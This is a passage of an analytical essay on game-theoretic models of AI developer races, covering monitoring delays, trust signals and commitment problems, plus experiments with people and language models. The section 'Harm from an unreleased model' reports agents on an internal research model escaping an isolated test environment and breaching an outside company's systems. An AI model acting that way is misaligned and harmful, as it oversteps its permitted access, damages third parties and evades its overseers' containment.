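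### Tacit restraint without a shared danger

Information lags have a similar effect on firms that face no risk of disaster. *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty in Information Technology* (Weyant and Yao, 2005) models two firms researching the same product. The product's market value varies randomly, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole market. Research has an ongoing cost, and a firm can suspend and resume it.

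Each firm invests when the market value is above some trigger level. If they coordinated, the two firms would set a higher trigger and wait longer than they do as competitors, because otherwise both would pay for a race that only one can win. But if one firm waits for the higher value, the other does better by starting sooner.

The firms can sustain the longer wait without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion. Each holds back until it sees that the other has started early, and from then on uses the lower, competitive trigger. This threat works if each firm sees the other's actions after a short lag, but if the lag is long, both invest early to avoid being beaten. Weyant and Yao calculate a lower limit on the lag, below which the threat always works, and an upper limit, above which it always fails. Their conditions do not determine whether it works between the two limits.

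The limits depend on how soon the research is likely to succeed, because retaliation is useless once a firm has won. If each firm succeeds at a rate of 10 per cent a year, there is an 82 per cent chance that the race is still open after a one-year lag. At a rate of 50 per cent a year, the chance is 37 per cent. Firms must therefore see each other's actions sooner when the success rate is higher.

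Rapid market growth also makes restraint harder to sustain. Retaliation hurts only while the market value is low enough for the two triggers to lead to different decisions, and a growing market may soon rise above that level. A shrinking market weakens the threat of retaliation too, though less. As volatility rises, the lag that firms can tolerate first lengthens and then shortens.

These patterns come from numerical examples in a preliminary draft. They suggest that AI developers, with fast-growing sales and frequent breakthroughs, would hold back for commercial reasons alone only if they learned of each other's actions unusually quickly. The danger they share is a further reason to hold back that the firms in Weyant and Yao's model lack. Weyant and Yao wrote partly for competition regulators, who would see such restraint as harming customers.

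### Why one-shot models reach a different answer

Making capabilities public can increase the danger in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, whereas hidden progress makes restraint harder in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. These results are compatible because the players in each model have different options for acting on what they learn.

In the one-shot models, a developer that learns a rival is close can cut safety to get ahead without provoking a response, so knowing the rival's position doesn't deter it. Fudenberg and Koh point out that Armstrong's race raises no questions about observing and coordinating over time.

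Under the yearly payoffs at the start of this section, a developer that cheats in a one-round game gets 4 instead of 3 and never faces a response. Even if its rival learns of the breach a minute later, the rival has no decision left to make. If the game continues, the rival's response to the same news lowers the cheat's payoff by 1 in every later year.

Developers in the two models also lack different information. In Armstrong's model, the gap between teams is fixed, but the teams may not know how large it is. In the deployment-lag model, developers know they start level but cannot see whether the other has recently sped up. The deployment-lag model therefore leaves out cases where developers discover that a race is closer than they thought. Real test results would reveal both the gap and any change in it, so publishing them could tempt a close rival to cut corners but also reveal sooner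 if that rival sped up.

Which of these matters more depends on how much time is left in the race, because the one-shot models fit best near the end, when it is too late to respond. This seems to support the advice of Emery-Xu and colleagues to disclose early and keep secrets near the end. But if developers knew when disclosure would end, they would know that a breach after that date might go unanswered. They would then have reason to prepare for one beforehand, and that expectation could undermine restraint while disclosure was still in force. The developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model never reach a finish line, so their results do not address this problem.

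### Harm from an unreleased model

An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on the deployment-lag model's assumption that a hidden capability is harmless until its release. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity abilities of several models when agents running on them escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that an internal-only research model was mainly responsible (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

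An AI model that no customer could use had therefore harmed an outside company. The harm was far smaller than the disaster in the theoretical model, which ends every developer's profits, and one incident cannot show how likely such a disaster is. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The attack did not necessarily depend on a secret advance in capability. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quotes security engineer Matt Suiche as saying that technology available well outside the leading companies could achieve similar breaches.

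Pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh define it, is less safe than it looks if internal models are dangerous. The two developers keep their released models at the safety threshold, so their internal models are always *gL* above it. This counts as safe in Fudenberg and Koh's model because safety research catches up before release. If the hazard of 0.9 also applied to internal models, both developers would face it permanently, and the value of pacing would fall from 0.400 to 0.294. To avoid the hazard, they would have to keep their internal models at the threshold and release models below it.

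If hidden capability were dangerous as soon as it was developed, racing in secret would be less tempting, because the extra profit would still arrive only after the lag. In the example, secret racing would be worth 0.313 with a lag of 0.5 and 0.298 with a lag of 1, and it would never be worth more than 0.345, whatever the lag. Pacing is worth 0.400, so it would remain the better choice however long the lag. The original model treats hidden capability as harmless, so it overstates the temptation to race in secret for a developer that takes the danger of its internal models seriously.

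A developer that believes its internal models are safely contained would not be restrained in this way. According to Geo News, OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated". A company with that belief would see little risk in racing internally and decide much as the original model predicts, while exposing its rivals to a danger they could not see.

*Racing to Ruin* places the hazard in development rather than use, which fits an accident during testing better. But it also assumes that the danger ends when development stops, whereas a company that stopped training new models could keep running and testing its existing ones. In their conclusion, Fudenberg and Koh consider a danger that stays at its current level after everyone stops. Stopping then prevents only further increases, so a developer stops when its proportional gain from continuing is at most λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′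 is the rate at which the hazard is rising.

Suppose the discount rate is 0.1, the gain from continuing is 0.5, and the hazard is 0.2 and rising by 0.2 per unit of time. The formula gives 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, which is more than the gain of 0.5, so the developer stops. If the hazard were higher by 1 at every level of technology, the formula would give 0.2/1.3, or 0.15, and the developer would continue. It would already expect to lose so much of its future that a little more danger would hardly matter. Greater danger makes stopping more attractive if the danger ends when development stops, but can make stopping less attractive if the danger persists.

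The incident also alerted rivals to OpenAI's hidden progress, because OpenAI's explanation disclosed that the research model existed and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but Avcioglu reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July. Hugging Face had already announced a breach by then. A rival or inspector who relied on OpenAI's own monitoring would have learned of the attack no sooner than OpenAI did.

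## Doubt about whether a rival will ever stop

News that a developer has stopped is useful only if its rival responds by stopping too. In the last part of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh allow each developer to doubt that the other will ever stop. A developer that is willing to stop alongside its rival may then keep racing because it expects to be left behind if it stops alone.

### The security dilemma

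States have long had the same fear about each other. In the security dilemma, as Jervis defines it, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Likewise, an AI developer that builds a data centre only to avoid falling behind still becomes a stronger competitor to its rival.

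Jervis argues that the security dilemma almost disappears when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because peaceful states can then recognise each other. Forts, for example, cannot be used to invade. AI has no obvious equivalent, since a company that wants to keep up and one that wants to dominate buy the same chips and train similar models.

States that believe their own peaceful aims are obvious tend to misread how others react to them. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation need fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. On that view, any Soviet objection was evidence of hostile plans. A developer that thinks of itself as the careful one could draw the same conclusion when a rival speeds up in response to its latest model. States can also make the opposite mistake, as Jervis argues Britain did in the 1930s when it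 treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances.

How much trust a state needs depends on what it would lose by being wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself, but Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. A developer with a long lead can, like Britain, wait for a rival to reveal itself.

### Small risks as evidence of intent

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that distrustful states can reassure each other with costly signals. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model with numbers, which can also describe two types of AI developer:

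| Type of developer | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to stop | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Determined to win | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Each developer knows whether it is willing to hold back, but not whether its rival is. If they play only once, a willing developer holds back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that its rival is willing too.

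Kydd adds a preliminary round with different stakes. Suppose each developer sees a one in three chance that the other is willing. A determined developer that races in the preliminary round gains 1, multiplied by the size of that round relative to the main one. But racing reveals its type, so it loses the chance to exploit a willing rival in the main round, which is worth 2 × 1/3. It therefore pretends to be willing if the preliminary round is less than two thirds the size of the main one. A willing developer will risk holding back if the preliminary round is at most twice the size of the main one. Between those limits, only willing developers hold back, so holding back proves that a developer is willing.

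Such a range exists however low trust is, but it is very narrow when trust is low. If the chance that the rival is willing is one in ten, the preliminary round must be 20 to 25 per cent of the size of the main one. Jervis recommends dividing a large agreement into small steps so that nobody loses much from a breach. In Kydd's model, however, the steps can be too small, because a determined rival would honour them and wait to cheat on a larger one.

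Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the players at random, assigned each to be willing or unwilling to cooperate, and told them the chance that their partner was willing. When the preliminary round was worth a fifth of the main one, fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves in the preliminary round came from willing players. When it was worth twice as much as the main round, nearly 85 per cent did. Two willing players cooperated most often when the preliminary stakes were between these levels, as Kydd predicted.

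Cooperation was still much rarer than the model implies. When players had only a one in three chance of a willing partner, pairs of willing players failed to cooperate in the main round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and each player saw the partner's first move immediately, but AI developers would have neither advantage.

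### Stopping first and stopping together

In *Racing to Ruin*, the untrustworthy type is more extreme because it never stops. The other type, which Fudenberg and Koh call rational, stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. Each developer is rational with probability *p*, and Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds ℓ = *p*/(1 − *p*). Odds of 1 mean an even chance that a developer is rational, and odds of 0.09 mean a chance of about 8 per cent.

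Their example keeps the payoffs from the case of delayed news: 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 (the race value) if both race forever, and 0.74 (*V*₀) for a developer that stops when its rival never does.

One way to end the race is for a developer to stop first and hope that its rival is rational and hears the news before disaster strikes. This is better than racing forever if

ℓ ≥ (race value − *V*₀)/(stop value − race value),

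where the stop value is what stopping first is worth against a rational rival. Faster news raises the stop value, so less trust is needed.

The other way is for rational developers to stop together on a date they both expect. Neither then has to wait for the other to hear the news. But each could keep racing past the date and stop only when it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival did stop on the date, waiting for proof is worth

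*V*ᵂ = (*r* + ω)/(*r*(ω + *r* + λ − α)),

where ω is again the rate at which news arrives. This is less than the 10 from stopping on time, because the danger continues until the proof arrives. But if the rival never stops, waiting saves the developer from falling behind alone. Provided ω is at least β, stopping together can last only if

ℓ ≥ (race value − *V*₀)/(1/*r* − *V*ᵂ).

Faster news makes waiting cheaper, so more trust is needed.

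With an average delay of 2, these conditions divide trust into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Trust | What rational developers do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Low | Never stop |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Medium | Either both stop at once or neither ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | High | Can stop at once, and are less likely to race forever the higher the trust |

The boundaries are low because a safe future is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. In the medium zone, the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt.

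High trust does not guarantee a stop, because each developer may still wait for the other to stop first. The longer neither stops, the more each doubts that its rival is rational, since a rational rival might have stopped by now. If the doubt grows large enough, a developer no longer benefits from stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh divide the high-trust boundary by the actual odds that a developer is rational, and show that the chance of two rational developers racing forever is at most the square of that ratio. With the same delay, that limit is 24 per cent if each has a 30 per cent chance of being rational, and about 4 per cent if the chance is 50 per cent.

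### How faster news can prevent a stop

Fudenberg and Koh use odds of 0.09 to illustrate the conflict between these effects. The table gives the value of each course of action at three news rates. Racing forever is worth 1.18 at all three.

| News rate | Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping together | Waiting for proof that the rival stopped on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
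| 1 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.27 | 1.51 | 1.79 |

At a news rate of 0.3, a developer that expects its rational rival to stop on the date does best to stop too. At a rate of 1, it does better to wait for proof. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops, no proof arrives, and both get 1.18. Stopping first is still too risky at that rate, but at a rate of 3 it is better than racing forever, so one developer can stop first and the other can follow.

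Stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once the news rate rises above about 0.43, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79. Between those rates, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. A monitoring system that cut the average delay from 3.3 to 1 would therefore remove the only way these developers had of stopping.

This is weak support for slow monitoring. At a rate of 0.3, racing forever is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes a joint stop possible but does not guarantee it. Very fast news does not guarantee one either. At odds of 0.09, the chance that two rational developers race forever is at most 66 per cent at a news rate of 3, and at most 30 per cent if news is instant. If the odds are below about 0.049, the developers never stop, however fast the news travels.

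Faster news also does this harm only within a narrow range of trust, which in the example runs from about a 7 to a 12 per cent chance that the rival is rational. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down. Within it, rational developers could do little about the overall danger anyway, because one developer that never stops is enough to cause a disaster. If each developer has a 9 per cent chance of being rational, both are rational less than 1 per cent of the time.

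If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the problem would arise at more plausible levels of trust. Faster news could then prevent a joint stop when the chance that the rival was rational was between about 34 and 42 per cent. Both developers would be rational roughly one time in seven, so their failure to coordinate would matter more.

The temptation to wait for proof also depends on whether stopping is permanent. If developers could restart, one that stopped on the agreed date and heard nothing from its rival might do so. The rival would then gain less by waiting, and getting news quickly would be more useful because developers would soon learn who had failed to stop.

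### What could show a willingness to stop

A signal changes a rival's mind only if a developer willing to stop is more likely to send it than one that isn't. It multiplies the odds that the developer is willing by the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose 95 per cent of willing developers would praise a pause, and so would 90 per cent of those that would never stop. Hearing the praise raises the odds from 0.09 to 0.095. If half of willing developers would make some sacrifice, but only 5 per cent of the others would, seeing that sacrifice raises the odds from 0.09 to 0.9. With an average delay of 2, the praise leaves trust in the low zone and the sacrifice moves it well into the high zone.

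At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei supported a pause that every competitor would join. Their support was closer to praise than to a commitment, because it didn't bind them to do anything unless their rivals acted too. The pledges developers made in 2026 call for the same caution unless breaking them has serious consequences for the developers.

Statements can be informative if others act on them at their own expense. In *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, businesses make expensive preparations when a leader promises to cooperate. A leader who intended to cheat would not want to mislead them into wasting that money, so the promise is some evidence of an intent to cooperate, although imperfect markets can weaken the effect. An AI company that told its investors and chip suppliers to plan for a pause might be believed for a similar reason, if it needed their goodwill later.

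Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two ways of describing the same incentive. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot copy the leap. A published set of ethical principles is more like the bright colours of poisonous frogs, which harmless frogs can copy.

By Kydd's reasoning, the signal has to be harder to send for a company that means to race than for one willing to stop. Expense alone doesn't ensure this, because a rich company that meant to race could pay for an expensive gesture. A developer could, for example, delay a valuable training run for three months and let its rival verify the delay. A company determined to win would find the lost time harder to accept. But the rival would have to rule out other explanations, such as a power shortage or a fault in the model, and the delay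 would have to be long enough that a determined company would not accept it just to appear trustworthy.

Signals can also become less reliable once companies are rewarded for sending them. Rosenstock cites a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. If regulators or customers rewarded each announced pause, companies could schedule pauses for when they had no training run planned. Publishing more information does not necessarily help, because a company can release a lot of accurate data and leave out what matters. Rosenstock suggests that the quantity of disclosure might still be a rough signal.

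### A rival that stops later than it should

A company that never stops, whatever the evidence, is an extreme case. A rival may just think the danger is smaller, and in *Racing to Ruin* developers stop later when the hazard is lower.

Suppose the proportional gain from continuing is always 0.5. Developer A thinks the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows by a factor of e^0.4 per unit of time, so it wants both to stop at time 2.29, when the hazard reaches 0.5. Developer B thinks the hazard is always half as large as A thinks, so it wants to stop at 4.02. Each can see when the other stops. A cannot reduce the danger by stopping before B, because the hazard depends on whoever is ahead, so A also races until 4.02, when both stop.

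This doubt delays the stop but does not prevent it. The extra 1.73 units of racing carry a 71 per cent chance of disaster by A's estimate of the hazard and a 46 per cent chance by B's.

If the hazard is constant, a milder disagreement can have the same effect as a rival that never stops. In the main example, the hazard is 1 and the gain from continuing is 0.5. A rival that believed the hazard was 0.4 would continue forever, even after learning that the other developer had stopped, so the other developer could not distinguish it from the irrational type.

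Unlike the irrational type, however, a rival that underestimates the danger could change its mind if it saw convincing evidence of the hazard.

Jervis points out that leaders committed to the status quo cannot bind their successors. A developer might correctly judge that its rival's current chief executive would stop, and still worry about who will be in charge when the time comes to stop.

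## How people and language models play the race game

Game theory usually assumes that players work out their best response, but real people may not. In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, players who were willing to cooperate often failed to do so. That game had only two rounds, and no player could pull ahead. Researchers have also studied a longer game that is explicitly a race, using simulated populations, paid volunteers and language models.

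### How unsafe play spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race in which two developers need a fixed number of steps to reach a prize. At each step they choose safe or unsafe development. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed *s*. The first to finish takes the prize, and they share it if they finish together. They also earn a small income at each step.

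Unsafe developers risk a personal setback that wipes out everything they have earned. A developer that is always unsafe suffers one with probability *p*, and a developer that is unsafe half the time faces half that risk. In the basic version the setback doesn't hurt the rival, though Han and colleagues report similar results when it does.

Suppose *p* is 60 per cent and *s* is 1.5, so an unsafe developer finishes in two thirds of the time a safe one takes. The table gives one developer's expected share of the prize per unit of time, ignoring the small income from each step. A developer that wins the whole prize at the safe speed gets 1 per unit of time.

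| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk rises to 70 per cent, the values in the second row fall to 0.45 and 0.225, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary dynamics, in which strategies spread through a population as players copy others who are doing better, rather than assuming that developers work out their best strategies from this table. A player compares its payoff with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and β is the strength of imitation. If β is 0.1 and the other player earns 10 more, the chance of copying is 73 per cent. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

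In this population, unsafe play spreads if it earns more on average than safe play against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. In the table, unsafe play averages 0.45 and safe play averages 0.25. When the prize matters much more than the income along the way, safe play spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent in the example. But developers would all earn more if they all played safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent. Between those two levels, copying leads them to unsafe play, which leaves them all worse off.

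Han and colleagues see no need for regulation below 33 per cent, because everyone in the race gains from speed. However, they measure social welfare by the developers' own payoffs, which leaves out harm to the public. When the prize is very distant and the income from each step matters more, copying can make developers more cautious than is best for them as a group.

The result also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found that unsafe play was almost as common when each player competed only with its neighbours on a grid as in the original model, where every player can meet every other. It was much less common in networks where a few players had many connections and most had few. They suggest that regulators could influence everyone by concentrating on the well-connected players.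 But the leading AI companies all compete with each other, so they are closer to the original model.

Evolutionary dynamics is a good model for companies that release product after product and can copy whatever sold well. It fits less well if the race happens only once, because there are no earlier winners to copy.

### What people did

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a version of this game on people recruited online. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. Each pair played at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1.0 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points in each round, depending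 on the choices made.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost them all their earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The number of unsafe choices hardly varied with the maximum:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
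| 90% | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk of a setback was 90 per cent, two players who always chose unsafe would each expect about 7 points from a nine-round race, compared with 59 if they always chose safe. But a player with any lead, however small, won the whole prize. Against a rival that always played safe, a player could win by choosing unsafe just once, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and an expected score of 99 points, so choosing unsafe was not necessarily reckless. AI developers might have less reason to take such a risk if a small lead were worth less to them than it was in this game.

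The higher figure for the 10 per cent group is weak evidence that lower risk encourages unsafe play. The researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of the people in it came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After the researchers allowed for nationality and other personal characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

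The rival's last move was a better guide to what players would do. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. There is less evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that of falling behind. When both players had just chosen safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates showed the opposite pattern, with those in the lead more likely to choose unsafe again.

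The evolutionary model matches these results only if imitation is very weak. When imitation is strong, the model favours players who always choose unsafe at the lowest risk level, and at the highest level it favours players who start safe and then copy their rival. To fit the volunteers' choices, the researchers fixed a high rate of random exploration and reduced β, the strength of imitation, from 2 to 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who earns 50 points more, compared with 50 per cent if the choice were random.

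### A hidden end and a visible rival

The players did not know which round would be the last, but after every round they saw their rival's choice, progress, earnings and risk. A hidden end can help players hold back, because in a known last round either could take the lead without fear of a response. A player who saw a rival choose unsafe in round 5 or later had an 80 per cent chance of getting to respond before the race ended.

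Hiding the rival's choices would have the opposite effect. If players learned of each choice two rounds late, the chance of responding in time would fall to 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The experiment had no such delay, so it does not test the earlier predictions about detection lags. It also does not test the predictions about private capability, because neither player had a capability to hide.

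The danger also fell only on the winner, who could lose a few pounds to a setback while the rival's earnings stayed the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, a disaster ends both developers' profits. The volunteers therefore had no reason to fear their rival's unsafe choices, except that those choices might help the rival win the race.

### What language models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Each model played against itself, producing records of 60 players, which the researchers compared with the records of the 340 people.

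| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. GPT-5-nano rarely chose unsafe at any level of risk. The three Gemini models chose unsafe less often as the risk rose, and Gemini-3-Flash went from 100 per cent unsafe choices to 54 per cent.

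Claude Opus 5's choices made sense for two identical players. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two players who always choose unsafe would average about 61 points each, compared with 59 for two who always choose safe. At 90 per cent, two who always choose unsafe would average far less than two who always choose safe. A model that nearly always makes the same choice in the same situation can coordinate with a copy of itself without trust, whereas the volunteers were playing against strangers, as AI companies would be.

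People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues grouped the players by their moves and positions in the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns. People appeared in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three, all mostly safe. A model with the same average as people, such as GPT-5.4-nano, is therefore not a good substitute for them.

The wording of the instructions had a very large effect on the models. Pham and colleagues used six descriptions of the executive in charge of each company, ranging from very risk-averse to very risk-seeking. Switching from the most risk-averse description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the volunteers' own attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gamble before the race, had almost no relation to how often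 they made unsafe choices.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven in the table. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. Larger models may do better. Still, a model could choose "safe" because the word sounds responsible, or because similar games appeared in its training data, without weighing the payoffs.

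In another test, Pham and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and set the race in different stories. The story affected the model's choices in six comparisons when P meant safe, but made no difference when Q meant safe, although the game was the same. The model had failed the comprehension test for this version, so they do not treat the result as evidence of strategy.

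These experiments are better evidence about AI systems that might one day make such decisions than about the people who run AI companies. Even for AI systems, the results apply only to the particular models and instructions tested.

### Races with more players

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Number of players | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
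|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players increased, and there are no human results for comparison. Adding players also changed the payoffs, so the results can't isolate the effect of extra competition. If everyone chose safe, each player gained about 0.33 points a round in a three-player race but lost 0.2 in a five-player race, because more players shared the same income while each still lost the same number of points for choosing safe.

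### Role-play with secret research

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players could hide their progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the United States, China and two technology companies. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but conference games had 20 to 60. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

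On each turn, the teams chose their actions without knowing what the others would do. After the turn, they could also keep their policies or their division of research effort secret from everyone but the game's facilitator. Teams often tried to uncover each other's research through espionage, and sometimes stole it.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the companies in the game almost always ended up racing, even when all research was public. The companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it in their own research.

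Players agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly in only a few games. Facilitators sometimes asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research resources would not. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players already knew about the dangers of AI, so ignorance probably doesn't fully explain their choices.

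These findings do not show how often coordination failed. They come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators had also helped design the game and decided the results of players' actions, so their expectations could have influenced both what happened and what they remembered.

The rules also encouraged racing. Teams had victory conditions, and the designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted. Games lasted less than five hours on average, so a team that broke an agreement near the end had little time to face the consequences. Executives who expect to deal with the same rivals for years have more to lose by breaking an agreement.

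Role-play can reveal moves that a game with only two choices leaves out, such as stealing a rival's research or publicly supporting a treaty while secretly breaking it. But the 43 games had no control group. To measure the effect of hidden progress, the facilitators would have needed to randomly assign similar groups to games with and without secret research.

Language models could make such comparisons much cheaper. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models played out nuclear crises between fictional states, and notes that models can play thousands of games. Researchers could run an AI race that many times, hiding research in some runs and revealing it in others. This would show how secrecy affects those models, but Pham and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that people would react the same way.

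## Why promises to slow down are hard to keep, and what could bind them

A developer can agree in good faith to slow down and still break the agreement a year later, because its position has improved and the old terms no longer suit it. A rival that foresees this may refuse to agree in the first place. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed how this kind of commitment problem can lead states to fight even when they know everything about each other.

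### A deal worth less than a fight

Two sides, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. They can share it peacefully or fight once, after which the winner takes everything that remains. A would win with probability 0.7 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second, because B is growing stronger. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. As in Fearon's model, the rising side, B, proposes a division, and A accepts it or fights.

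In the second period, A could expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so B offers it 0.2 and keeps 0.8. In the first period, B can offer at most the whole prize, which is worth 1, so peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A. Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, so A fights.

Both sides would prefer a different deal, in which A gets the whole prize now and 0.4 later. A would end up with 1.4 and B with 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 if they fought at once. But by the second period A would settle for 0.2, and nobody could make B hand over the rest of the promised 0.4. A has no doubts about B's strength or motives. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack.

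The result depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining side, here A, makes them. B would then accept 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in the second period, leaving A with 0.4, so peace could be worth 1.4 to A and there would be no fight. Powell finds that peace breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example they save 0.2, while the amount B can secure by fighting rises by only 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. If A made the offers, it would fight only if its later chance of winning fell below 0.2.

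A smaller shift also prevents the fight. If A's chance fell to 0.5 instead of 0.3, peace could be worth up to 1.4 to A even with B making the demands. Raising the cost of fighting helps less than one might expect, because it also lowers the amount B must offer A later. With B making the demands, A fights unless the cost is above 0.4.

The advantage of surprise can cause the same problem even when neither side is growing stronger. Suppose a prize is worth 1, whoever strikes first wins it with probability 0.65, and each side again loses 0.1 if they fight. Each side can expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 0.55 to leave the other alone. Together they need at least 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth.

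Repeated dealings do not always help. Fearon compares states in this position to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Neither can deter a betrayal by threatening to punish it later, because the victim would be dead.

### What carries over to developers and to states

The closest an AI company comes to a fight is sprinting for a lead that its rivals can't close. Suppose company A has better models today, but company B will open a much larger data centre next year, and the two agree to develop AI slowly. Once the data centre is running, B could ask for looser terms, and A would have less to threaten it with. A might therefore sprint now, even if it believed B had signed in good faith.

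B could reassure A by giving up some of its new strength, for example by leasing part of the data centre to A. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do the same, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

The danger of AI makes a sprint less attractive than a fight. In the example where B makes the demands, suppose any fight also had a 10 per cent chance of destroying everything. Fighting at once would then be worth 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.16 to A. The peace B could credibly offer would be worth 1.17, which reflects the added risk of a later fight. Any chance of disaster above about 9 per cent makes peace the better choice for A. This risk discourages early fighting more than an extra expense would, because it takes away a share of the winner's gains, and those gains are largest in an early fight.

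A developer also usually survives a rival's cheating and can speed up again, so the threat of a renewed race has some force. But if a few months' lead could give one developer a permanent advantage, retaliation may come too late, as it would for the gunslingers.

The largest difference between companies and great powers is that a government can pass a law to fine companies that break their promises, while no authority can reliably fine a great power. But competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to hold back their products as a cartel, so the companies might need a government's permission to make such an agreement.

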